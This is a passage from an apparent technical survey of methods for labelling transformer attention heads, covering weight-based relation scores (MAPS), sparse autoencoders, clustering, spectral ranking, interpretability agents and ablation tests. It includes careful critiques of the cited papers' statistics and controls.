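The country-to-capital result is strong evidence that the ranking finds heads that matter for the model's performance on this task. It does not test the 15% threshold for labelling a head as implementing the relation, because Elhelo and Geva removed heads with any score above zero, up to a fixed limit. Well over half of the 75 heads they removed scored below the threshold. Removing only the 31 labelled heads would show whether the threshold is sensible.

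The random heads could come from any layer, whereas heads with high relation scores are concentrated in the middle and upper layers. The other tasks partly control for this, since general damage to those layers should have lowered accuracy on those tasks too. Accuracy did fall on one of them, adjective to comparative.

The effect was often much weaker in the Llama-3.1 models, although it exceeded both comparisons for 9 of 11 relations. Removing 133 heads for country to language lowered the 70B model's accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.90, and removing 154 for noun to pronoun left it at 0.98. In the 8B model, accuracy on English to Spanish rose from 0.94 to 0.97 after the removal of 54 heads. Other components may have compensated for the missing heads, or may already have been producing most of the answer. A high relation score shows what a head can write, but the model may be able to get the same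 answer from other components.

### Heads outside the known circuits

In GPT-2 small, MAPS labelled all three name movers from the IOI circuit as name copiers and both negative name movers as name suppressors. It also found 21 other name-copying heads, six of which Wang and colleagues had listed as backups. In GPT-2 medium, it found the movers and capital heads that Merullo and colleagues had described, along with 31 other name copiers and 15 other capital heads. Elhelo and Geva left five heads out of this comparison because a figure labelled them as movers without explanation in the text.

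The extra heads may copy names only on some prompts, as head 8.11 in GPT-2 small does. Its relation score from the weights is 0.88. The score from its actual output is only 0.23 on "This is a document about" followed by a name, but rises to 0.92 on a prompt that lists names next to copies of themselves. The head is able to copy names in both cases, and its attention pattern determines whether it does. When Elhelo and Geva forced the extra heads to attend to the name, the correlation between the two scores was 0.94.

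These heads may have no part in IOI, so finding them does not show that the original circuit was incomplete. They are good candidates for circuits in other tasks that involve names.

### Describing a head without a list of relations

A search for 20 relations cannot find a twenty-first. For this reason, MAPS has another mode that starts from the head. It first measures how much the head's matrix stretches or shrinks each token's embedding e_t:

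saliency of token t = ‖e_t W_VO‖ / ‖e_t‖

It takes the 30 tokens with the highest saliency and lists the five highest entries in each one's row of M. GPT-4o then describes the pattern in these 30 lists, or answers "Unclear" if it finds none.

An earlier approach took the largest entries in the whole table. That favours tokens with long embedding vectors, and all the top entries may come from a single row. The two approaches select almost entirely different pairs. In GPT-2 xl, the average overlap (shared pairs divided by all pairs in either set) was 0.01.

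Some of the patterns are easy to recognise. Head 16.11 in Pythia 6.9B maps units of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". Head 22.13 maps medical terms to parts of the body, such as "retinal" to "eye". In GPT-2 xl, head 26.2 maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Klingon" to "starship". A researcher would be unlikely to list these operations in advance.

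GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in the two models. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20% to 60% in the early and last layers.

Five graduate students checked a random sample of 272 heads, counting a pattern only if it appeared in at least 20 of the 30 lines. They agreed with GPT-4o on whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students could not see. When the students did see a pattern, GPT-4o found it 95% of the time, and they rated fewer than 2% of those descriptions as poor.

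The errors therefore mostly inflate the coverage. At a 20% error rate, GPT-4o was wrong about roughly 54 heads, inventing patterns for about 47 and missing them in 7. If those 7 are 5% of the heads with visible patterns, about 140 heads had visible patterns, roughly half the sample. By that estimate, about a quarter of GPT-4o's descriptions were of heads with no visible pattern. Anyone using the published descriptions should also look at the 30 lines.

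The table also gives a rough idea of how general a head is. Elhelo and Geva measured how unevenly saliency is spread across the vocabulary, and how many different tokens are the top output for at least one input. Heads in early layers tend to act strongly on a few tokens, while later heads act on a wider range of inputs but map them to fewer outputs.

### What the OV table cannot show

MAPS leaves out the QK circuit, so it cannot show where a head attends. An induction head and a name mover may both appear as copying heads, and a previous-token head may have no recognisable relation. The method also ignores the biases of the value and output matrices.

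MAPS can only represent operations as pairs of single tokens, which excludes idioms, multi-token answers and anything about position. For example, the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit mostly send a position signal to the name movers' queries, and multiplying that signal by the unembedding would probably produce meaningless tokens. The same limitation may explain the low coverage in early layers, which often write information for later layers rather than for the logits. An "Unclear" result from MAPS is therefore weak evidence that a head has no function.

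### Later surveys of head weights

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, add the missing attention side. They use singular value decomposition to split W_QK into a sum of matching directions:

W_QK = Σ λ_i q_i k_iᵀ

Each pair raises the attention score when the query token has a large component along q_i and the key token has a large component of the same sign along k_i, by an amount that depends on λ_i. They split W_OV in the same way, then have a language model describe the text that activates each direction. Finding that text requires running the model, which MAPS avoids.

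In head 11.25 of Llama 3.2-1B, one query direction responds to festivals, and the direction paired with it responds to months and holidays. The head attends from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", and setting the pair's λ to zero weakened this attention. Other directions in the same head concern places, so a single description of the head would be incomplete.

Cho and colleagues score a description by testing how well it predicts which texts activate the direction. Many scores were high, but they do not treat this as evidence that the directions are meaningful, because earlier work had obtained plausible descriptions even for random features. The same concern applies to MAPS, which used random matrices to test only its relation scores. Running GPT-4o on lists from random matrices would show how often it reports patterns in noise.

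Two other surveys deal with the dependence on tokens. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) study the image half of CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. The image half has no output vocabulary, so they compare each direction that a head writes with a large pool of short phrases. Their algorithm builds the direction from several phrases, adding one at a time and favouring phrases related to those already chosen. They argue that using the nearest matches alone might label a direction for "a red apple" as only "red" or only "apple". One head's main direction was a mixture of "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

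Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, use neither tokens nor phrases. They look for heads whose OV matrix, applied twice, gives nearly the same result as applying it once, apart from a constant:

W_OV W_OV ≈ α W_OV

Between 4% and 8% of heads in six models with 2.8 to 235 billion parameters come close to satisfying this equation. When Feng and Li paired value and output matrices from different heads in the same layer, none did, so the property depends on how each head's two matrices fit together. A head that copies everything it reads would satisfy the equation with a positive α, and one that erases everything it reads would do so with a negative α. A country-to-capital head would not satisfy it, because its output for "France" is "Paris", and "Paris" has no capital to look up.

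## Surveying every head from its activations

Surveys like MAPS rely on a head's weights, but some of what a head does appears only when the model runs on text. Researchers have used four main methods to survey heads from their activations, none of which requires a complete list of head types in advance.

| Method | What the researcher gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Ten features for each head, from which a person infers a role | Training one autoencoder per layer, then reading over a thousand features |
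| Clustering | Groups of heads, or groups of patterns within a head, without names | Recording and grouping up to 200 million attention patterns |
| Spectral ranking | A list of the heads whose output varies most, without roles | Running many saved versions of the model |
| Language-model agents | A written description of each head's role in one task | About 14 tool calls per head |

### Reading sparse autoencoder features

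A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few active features, each with its own direction and strength. One feature in a two-layer model is active when "board" followed an earlier copy of the current token, and it raises the logit of "board". Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder for each attention layer of GPT-2 small and used the features to describe all 144 heads.

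Each autoencoder covers a whole layer, because a feature may depend on several heads. Its input is the output of all 12 heads before W_O, placed end to end, which makes 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. A feature's direction d_i also has 768 numbers and divides into 12 slices, one for each head. The share of feature i credited to head k is

h_ik = ‖d_i,k‖ / Σ_j ‖d_i,j‖

In a layer with three heads, slices of length 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give the first head 60% of the credit. With 12 heads, an even split would give each head about 8%, but for one feature in layer 7, head 7.9 received 49%.

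For each head, Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the highest shares and looked at the texts where they were most active, the positions their signal came from and the tokens they promoted. Anything the ten had in common suggested a role for the head. Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly had features for single tokens and short phrases. Features in layers 4 to 9 were more abstract, and those in the last layer were mostly grammatical again. Some heads had new roles, such as head 8.1, which seems to copy prepositions.

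The readings matched several labels from earlier work, although the annotator mostly did not know which heads others had studied. All ten features of head 6.9 concerned induction, all ten of 4.11 fitted a previous-token head, and eight of the ten of 3.0 fitted a duplicate-token head. Head 4.7, which Yamagiwa and colleagues called an identity head, looked like a weak duplicate-token head. The two labels are compatible, since a head that matches identical tokens could attend both to the current token and to earlier copies. But some heads in the IOI circuit had no features reflecting their IOI role, perhaps because that role is a small part of what they do.

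A better test is to check predictions drawn from the features without using the autoencoder. The features of head 5.1 suggested that it does induction mainly when at least two tokens in a row match, while those of 5.5 suggested that one match is enough. On random sequences, 5.1's induction score rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the match grew longer, while 5.5 already scored 0.7 on short matches. Kissane and colleagues then altered real text with long matches so that only one token matched. The average score of 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still scored 0.43.

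The features also helped explain how the induction heads in the IOI circuit encode the position of the repeated name, a question Wang and colleagues had left open. Three important features in layer 5 were active on repeated names that had earlier come just before or after "and". To test whether the signal depends on position relative to "and", Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the subject with outputs from other sentences. These sentences had different names, a longer opening and more text between the two mentions, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zeroing those outputs counts as 0%. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%, which suggests that the signal depends heavily, though not entirely, on the word "and".

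The weakest step is choosing the ten features. The share h_ik ignores how often a feature is active, so a head's top ten may rarely be active. It also measures slices before W_O, which can stretch or shrink what the head writes. Ten related features are only weak evidence that a head has a single role, and for about 90% of heads the ten were not all closely related.

The autoencoders are imperfect too. Replacing a layer's output with their reconstructions recovered 76% to 99% of the loss difference caused by zeroing the layer. People could interpret 60% to 97% of the features, but these figures come from 30 features per layer and have margins of error of 10 points or more in most layers.

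*Head Pursuit* (2025) compares each head's output with a fixed dictionary of interpretable directions, so it doesn't require training an autoencoder. The researcher has to name a property first, such as colours or numbers, so the method is better for finding heads that play a role the researcher already suspects than for discovering new roles.

### Clustering attention patterns

Clustering groups heads by similarity, and the researcher then interprets the groups. Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, clustered the 384 heads of BERT-large. They described each head with 21 numbers, averaged over 1,000 passages: its attention to the current token, to each of 16 ranges of distance, and to four kinds of special token or punctuation mark. They then used k-means to sort the heads into four clusters.

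To see which clusters mattered, they either set all the attention weights in a cluster to zero or spread each head's attention evenly over the text. The table shows accuracy on a question-answering test, on which the intact model scored 82.9%.

| Cluster | Share of heads | Accuracy, attention set to zero | Accuracy, attention spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense: attention spread widely | 26.0% | 79.9% | 74.7% |
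| Diagonal: mostly nearby tokens | 25.6% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Dense and vertical: a mixture | 34.1% | 73.3% | 9.1% |
| Vertical: mostly special tokens | 13.3% | 81.4% | 53.2% |

The shares add up to only 99%. The diagonal share was probably 26.56%, or 102 heads, which would bring the total to exactly 384. The dense cluster has about as many heads as the diagonal one, so the number of heads removed does not explain why losing the diagonal heads was so much worse. The result also depends on what replaces a head's attention. Zeroing the vertical heads did little harm, but spreading their attention evenly lowered performance by almost 30 points. Like sink heads, they may normally write very little, and uniform attention would make them write something unhelpful.

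Choosing the number of clusters was partly subjective. When Guan and colleagues refitted the clusters on random halves of the data, at least 94% of the assignments stayed the same. But three or five clusters were also stable, and they chose four because people could interpret them. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) describes a similar choice for a model trained on proteins. Three clusters scored best on one standard criterion and two scored best on another, and the researchers chose three because they were easier to interpret.

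Averaging gives each head one description, which hides any change in behaviour between texts. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, instead clustered the individual patterns that each head produced. They studied three StarCoder2 models, which write code and have 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads, in four steps:

1. Treat each attention pattern on a 256-token input as an image, and take logarithms so that a few very large weights do not dominate.
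2. Train a vision model to fill in hidden parts of these images. Training on 72 million patterns took less than 100 GPU-hours.
3. Run the language model on 10,000 inputs for each of 11 tasks, mostly filling in a missing piece of Java code, and use the vision model to turn each pattern into 512 numbers.
4. For each head separately, compress its 110,000 patterns to eight numbers each and group them with an algorithm that does not need the number of clusters in advance.

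Most heads in the 3-billion-parameter model had only a few clusters. Many heads in the 7-billion-parameter model had far more, particularly in later layers, but the 15-billion-parameter model had fewer heads with many clusters.

A head with many clusters does not necessarily have many functions. Katzy and colleagues found that the vision model sometimes put similar square shapes of different sizes into separate clusters. The clustering also ran separately for each head, so "cluster 2" in one head does not correspond to "cluster 2" in another. The method shows how varied a head's patterns are, but it does not sort heads into types.

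One of the 11 tasks used random tokens as a check. Few clear patterns appeared on it, and the square shapes disappeared, so at least some of the patterns depend on meaningful input. A classifier given only the cluster labels predicted whether the model's answer was right with 55% to 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Katzy and colleagues then zeroed the heads whose clusters mattered most to the classifier. In the best case, this produced a net gain of 271 correct answers in 2,000 runs, which is the paper's headline improvement of 13.6%. The model had originally got half of those runs wrong, so the gain would probably be smaller where the model is usually right. Zeroing a few hundred heads eventually made the model fail completely. The clusters can help a researcher decide which heads to study, but they do not explain what those heads do.

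### Ranking heads by how much their output varies

Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the source of the selectivity thresholds discussed earlier, first ranks heads without any templates. The idea is that the output of a head doing useful work should vary with the input, while an idle head's output stays nearly the same.

Xu collects a head's output at one position over about 2,000 prompts and stacks the vectors into a matrix with singular values σ_i. The participation ratio (PR) is

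PR = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ²

This is the effective rank introduced earlier, except that it uses squared singular values. It roughly counts the directions in which the output varies. (Elsewhere, "participation ratio" often refers to 1 / Σ p_i², which gives somewhat different values.)

Suppose a, b, c and d are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and four heads each process four prompts:

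| Head | Output on the four prompts | p | PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends only to the sink | a, a, a, a | 1 | 1 |
| Distinguishes two cases | a, a, b, b | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| Retrieves a different word each time | a, b, c, d | 0.25 each | 4 |
| Same as the third, plus a constant vector of length 3 | a, b, c, d, each plus the constant | 0.925, then 0.025 three times | 1.4 |

The third head scores highest because its output depends on the content of the prompt. The fourth carries just as much information but scores much lower, because Xu's formula does not subtract the average output first. A high PR also does not mean the variation is useful. In the Pythia models, for example, first-layer heads start training with a PR of about 60 because their attention is random.

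For this reason, Xu adds up the PR over the course of training:

I = Σ_t max(PR_t − 1, 0) × Δlog(tokens_t)

The sum runs over saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. A head with a PR of 11 while training goes from 1 to 2 billion tokens gains 10 × log 2 = 6.9, and it gains the same amount if its PR is 11 between 10 and 20 billion. Heads that keep a high PR therefore rank above those that have one briefly. Xu used 89 checkpoints for the 124-million-parameter model. Many developers do not release checkpoints. For their models, Xu suggests using the final model with several prompt samples.

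Xu compared this integral with simpler rankings, such as the difference between a head's highest and lowest PR. On the 124-million-parameter model, it is unclear whether the integral was better at picking heads that fit one of the six attention classes. For the simpler ranking, 93% of the top 30 heads fit a class. For the integral, Xu reports 97% in one table and 93% in others, a difference of one head. The integral's top five heads had a much higher average selectivity, 5,791 compared with 155, but nearly all of that comes from head 6.9, whose selectivity of 27,776 contributes 5,555 to the average.

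### Precision at k and the 17–19% figure

Xu mainly measures success by precision at k, the share of the top k heads that fit one of the six classes with a selectivity of at least 30.

| Model | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 30 | k = 50 | k = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M model | 100% | 100% | 93% | | |
| Pythia 160M | 100% | 93% | 93% | | |
| Pythia 410M | 100% | 93% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

In Pythia 410M, at least 70% of all heads are first-token heads by the same threshold, so heads picked at random would have a precision of at least 70%, not much lower than the ranking's 81% at k = 80. The ranking may be more informative in the 124-million-parameter model, where only 20% of heads are first-token heads, but Xu does not report how many of its heads fit any of the six classes.

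Xu also concludes that about 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work, regardless of model size. Xu counts only the top 30 of 144 heads in the two smaller models and the top 80 of 384 in Pythia 410M. Both are 20.8% of the heads, so the result could not have been higher. Since 81–93% of the selected heads fit a class, a result between 17% and 19% was almost guaranteed. The largest model is also only about three times the size of the smallest, although Xu describes the range as eightfold.

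The supporting evidence is weak too. Xu points out that the share of heads above the noise floor for induction, described earlier, was also 18.1% in Pythia 160M and 18.5% in Pythia 410M. There is little reason to expect the two counts to agree, because this one covers one class with a very low threshold and the first covers six classes with a high one. The share also varied widely in the larger models, and Xu acknowledges that the figure isn't universal.

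The ranking is also a poor way to find the heads for a particular task in larger models. In the 124-million-parameter model, zeroing the top six heads nearly eliminated accuracy on the induction task, while zeroing random heads in the same layers cut it by only about a third. In Pythia 410M, zeroing the top six cut accuracy by only 43%. In the billion-parameter models, most of the top-ranked heads were in the first two layers and had output that varies with almost any change in the text. Xu therefore uses attention templates to find the induction heads and treats the ranking as a first filter.

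### Whether labels carry over to another training run

Surveying one model may reveal little about a second copy trained from a different random seed. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter recall model six times and looked for heads whose PR changed sharply as the model learned the task.

| Seed | Heads selected |
|---|---|
| 42 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.14, 0.15 |
| 271 | 6.1, 6.10, 7.9, 7.15 |
| 149 | 6.2, 6.5, 6.6, 6.7, 7.13 |
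| 256 | 5.10, 6.2, 6.4, 7.6, 7.13 |
| 123 | 5.5, 6.5, 6.11, 7.2, 7.4, 7.13 |
| 314 | 5.7, 5.14, 5.15, 7.0, 7.5 |

Head 7.13 probably recurs by coincidence, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary before training. The difference in layers is more interesting, since one model relied on the first layer and the others mainly on the last three.

The selections are less certain for seed 271 than for seed 42. With seed 42, the chosen heads showed changes in PR of about 20 to 23, compared with 12 for the next head. With seed 271, the changes were only 9 to 11, and some first-layer heads may have come close to that.

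Xu writes in a figure caption that removing one model's heads from another has no effect, but the paper's results table contradicts this for the pair discussed earlier. Removing the seed 42 heads from the seed 271 model halved its accuracy, possibly through general damage to the first layer. The reverse test had almost no effect.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, studied the same question with far more training runs, training small GPT-style models up to 50 times each. They matched heads by their attention patterns instead of their head numbers. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy and averaged the similarities. In an eight-layer model, the average was close to 1.0 in the most stable layer and about 0.70 in the least stable, which was near the middle. Training with AdamW, which limits weight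 growth, made heads in the deeper models more stable without noticeably affecting performance.

Even these scores may overstate stability, because Bali and colleagues let several heads match the same partner, and two heads that attend mostly to the first token will look alike whatever else they do. Similarity also fell with longer prompts.

The types of head a model develops may be more predictable than their locations. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked apparent previous-token heads in several training runs of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. The heads appeared at about the same point in every run, but in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

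Continuing to train a model changes its attention heads less than retraining it from scratch. Xu found five induction heads in the 124-million-parameter model, then continued training it on a different collection of web text. Only the same five heads passed the threshold afterwards. Both collections were English web text and the extra training was short, so a larger change of data could have a different effect.

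### Labels written by language-model agents

A language model can also design experiments on a head and write the head's label. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits that other researchers had already described. The agent received a list of each circuit's components, so it only had to explain them, not find them.

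For each component, the agent started with 20 prompts from the task and some initial results. It could look at attention patterns, project the head's output onto the vocabulary, or patch in activations from another prompt. In each round it proposed several hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between them, often with new prompts. It stopped when it had a final description, and Claude grouped the components with similar descriptions. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. At that rate, covering all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take about 2,000 calls per task.

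Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each description matched the published one. The agent's descriptions often matched the experts' but rarely perfectly. Overall, the agent did no better than a simpler system that wrote each description in one step from a fixed set of results. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that repeated testing did improve on one-step descriptions, but for autoencoder features and neurons rather than heads.

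Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust their own scores. One is that some of the published labels may be wrong or too simple. For example, earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia 160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. On 150 samples of general text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

A circuit in a Llama model that tracks which object is in which box had a similar problem. The original study labelled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which should attend to the correct object and copy it. In a set of 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object at least half the time. Head 15.5 did so in 90% of the examples and head 14.13 in 2%. An agent that described head 14.13 accurately could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the experts' label.

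The answers may also be in the model's training data. When asked about the IOI circuit without any experiments, Claude named most of the circuit's heads and their roles, including all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads, though it made some mistakes, such as listing head 2.2 as both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit from memory. Claude's explanations during the experiments never mentioned that it recognised the task, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. Claude did not recognise the box task, but it still guessed a mechanism broadly like the published one. A plausible guess has a good chance of being right because there are so few well-known types of head.

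To see how much the agent relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled copy:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

On the IOI task, accuracy fell sharply only when α was above 0.7. The agent was therefore using the experiments and not just its memory, but its good performance at lower levels of noise is harder to interpret. If a head gives the right name 0.8 of its attention, then at α = 0.6 that name keeps about 0.32, and a false peak of about 0.48 appears elsewhere. An agent that compares several prompts could still find the real peak if the false one moves from prompt to prompt. It could also ignore the noise and rely on its memory. Testing the agent on a newly discovered circuit would better separate these explanations.

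Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that does not use published labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They exchange the QK and OV circuits separately, measure how much the predictions change, and average the two changes. A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 (higher is better), then measures whether heads are closer to others in their own group than to those in the nearest other group.

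| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | One-step system's groups, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Every set of groups did better than chance, and the published groups usually did best. But the measure tests only the groups, so an agent could sort the heads correctly and still misdescribe what they do. The measure may also group two heads that have nothing in common if the model barely uses either, because exchanging their weights will change little.

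*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) tests the descriptions more directly by writing them as programs that can replace the heads in the model. A wrong program should then make the model perform worse. But almost any program would pass for a head that contributes little to performance, so the test also needs a comparison with the effect of removing the head.

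## Testing whether a label predicts a head's causal role

A label based on a head's attention implies a prediction about ablation. If a task requires moving a name, removing the model's name movers should reduce its performance on that task. For simple behaviours, such predictions can be quite accurate. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu removed the strongest previous-token heads from three models with about a billion active parameters each. Induction should depend on these heads because they write the information that induction heads use. Accuracy on the synthetic induction task fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1.00% to zero in OLMo 1B, and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE 1B-7B.

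The control is less convincing. Xu lists accuracies of 4.40%, 2.20% and 1.30% after removing random heads, but gives the same three numbers as the control for the much smaller induction groups. The previous-token heads may therefore never have had a matched control.

Tasks with several steps are a harder test, because many kinds of head could contribute.

### Four tasks in three models

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu tested the same three models on four tasks. Pythia and OLMo are ordinary dense models, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only 8 of 64 "expert" MLPs in a layer. The tasks were:

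- **IOI**, with 500 prompts.
- **Greater-than**, with 500 prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32.
- **Successor**, with 118 sequences of five items, such as days or months, to continue.
- **Variable binding**, with 500 prompts like "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in".

For each task, Xu scored every head on the attention that the task seemed to require, such as attention from the last position to the starting year, and took the top five. The induction heads and previous-token heads were two more groups. Xu ablated each head by replacing its output with the average of that output over the prompts.

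The table shows the group that Xu highlights in each case and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when it is removed. For IOI in OLMoE, this is the group whose removal lowered accuracy the most. Removing the previous-token heads had a larger effect, but it raised accuracy by 26 points. "Task heads" are the five heads chosen for that task.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
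| IOI | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name mover, −18 |
| Greater-than | Task heads, −69 | Task heads, −0.6 | Previous-token, −6 |
| Successor | Task heads, −38 | Task heads, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | Task heads, +37 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

Previous-token heads are the main group in five of the twelve results, and their effects on variable binding in OLMo and OLMoE are quite similar. The results are therefore more regular than Xu suggests in concluding that no two share the same main group at a comparable effect size. Xu also hypothesizes that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for many multi-step tasks, and leaves this to be tested on other models.

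The successor results are the least reliable. All five of OLMo's task heads are in the first layer. Removing them reduced accuracy to zero, but removing five random heads from that layer also lowered it by 57.5 points on average. The screen was meant to find heads that attend to the current token, but Pythia's top-ranked head, 3.5, gives that token only 7% of its attention and the previous token 91%. It is the model's strongest previous-token head, and it ranked first because it gives almost no attention to the remaining positions, which makes its selectivity ratio high.

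### IOI in the three models

The intact models ranked the right name first in 90.4% (Pythia), 87.8% (OLMo) and 58.6% (OLMoE) of IOI prompts. The next table shows how removing each group changed these percentages, in percentage points. For two of the groups, Xu repeated the matched-random control with ten sets of heads, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
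|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random, matched to name movers | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random, matched to S-inhibition | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

The label "name mover" predicts clear damage from removing heads only in OLMoE. In OLMo, removing random heads did more than half as much damage as removing the labeled ones. In Pythia, removing the heads that attend most selectively to the right name slightly improved accuracy.

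The largest effect, the 82-point drop in Pythia, has no ten-set control. One random set is not enough in this model, because accuracy in the induction study ranged from 0.65% to 36% across nine random sets, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. Still, general damage is unlikely to explain the drop, because removing the same previous-token heads left greater-than accuracy unchanged and reduced performance on variable binding by only 6 points. Such comparisons between tasks are worth making because *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that ablating one task's circuit harmed another task about as much as ablating that other task's own circuit.

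It is less clear how Pythia's previous-token heads contribute. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, previous-token heads act through induction heads, but removing Pythia's induction heads lowered performance by only 1 point. The usual threshold excludes weaker induction heads in this model, so the previous-token heads could still act through those. Path patching from the previous-token heads would show which later heads use their output.

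The table also understates the importance of Pythia's name movers. Removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, about twice the sum of their separate effects (26 points). The average logit difference fell from +4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. Xu interprets this as a redundant second route to the answer. That is plausible, but a control that removes ten random heads would strengthen the case.

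Removing the previous-token heads probably produced OLMoE's 26-point gain mostly by lowering other words relative to the right name, rather than by improving the choice between names. The intact model already ranked the right name above the subject in 99.6% of prompts, so in nearly all its errors another word outranked both.

Xu measures specificity by dividing a group's effect by the average effect of the random sets. For OLMoE's name movers the ratio is 34, but it is unstable because the random average is close to zero. With a standard deviation of 5.1 over ten sets, the standard error is about 1.6 points, three times the average itself. The ranking changes if groups are compared by how many standard deviations their effects are from their random averages. Pythia's S-inhibition heads are 3.9 standard deviations away, OLMoE's name movers 3.4, and OLMo's S-inhibition heads 2.7. Even a group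 that does more damage than all ten random sets has a p-value of 1/11, or 0.09, by the formula given earlier.

Despite these differences, circuits can carry over between models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examined models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that the IOI algorithm often stayed the same even when individual heads changed. That comparison varied training time and model size, whereas Xu compared models with different architectures and training data.

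### Which GPT-2 failed the IOI task

Xu used billion-parameter models partly because GPT-2 small seemed unable to do IOI. It ranked the right name first in only 13% of prompts. It also preferred that name to the subject's name only weakly, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' result.

The most likely explanation for the contradiction is that the two studies used different models. Xu writes "GPT-2 small" in the text but "GPT-2 124M" in the results table. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the first paper of the same series, Xu uses "GPT-2 124M" for a model with GPT-2's architecture trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using the open-source nanoGPT code. Wang and colleagues studied OpenAI's original GPT-2 small. Xu's IOI paper does not identify its 124M model further, so this explanation is not certain.

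One missing check is to run the four screens on OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which can do IOI and has a well-studied circuit. This would show whether the screens recover the known name movers and S-inhibition heads.

### The five outcomes

Xu sorts the results of these ablations into five categories.

| Outcome | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | Largest drop in performance for that task and model, at least 3 times the random effect | Name movers in OLMoE on IOI |
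| Secondary cause | Usually at least 10 points and 3 times the random effect, but another group has a larger one | S-inhibition heads in Pythia on IOI |
| Correlate | The expected attention, but little or no damage when removed | Name movers in Pythia on IOI |
| Interferer | Removal improves performance, for the group and for its heads individually | Task heads in Pythia on variable binding |
| Null | Within about one standard deviation of random removal, or at most twice its effect | Task heads in OLMoE on successor |

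The categories are useful because they convey more than "circuit found" or "no circuit found". For example, calling a group of heads a correlate means that the heads attend as expected but removing them does little harm.

The boundaries between these categories are loose, however. Correlates and nulls both have the right attention pattern and no clear effect, and the distinction depends on evidence that the answer was already in the residual stream before these heads acted. Xu also doesn't always apply the thresholds. Xu lists OLMo's name movers as secondary causes with a ratio of 1.8, but its successor heads as the main group for their task with a ratio of 1.4.

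A group of heads can also change category depending on the measure used. In OLMo, removing the greater-than heads barely changed accuracy but lowered the logit difference between later and earlier years by 1.98, from about 5. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads had a similar effect on IOI, as described earlier. Xu suggests that such heads adjust the model's confidence rather than decide the answer. A simpler explanation is that the right answer had a large enough lead to stay ahead after losing part of it.

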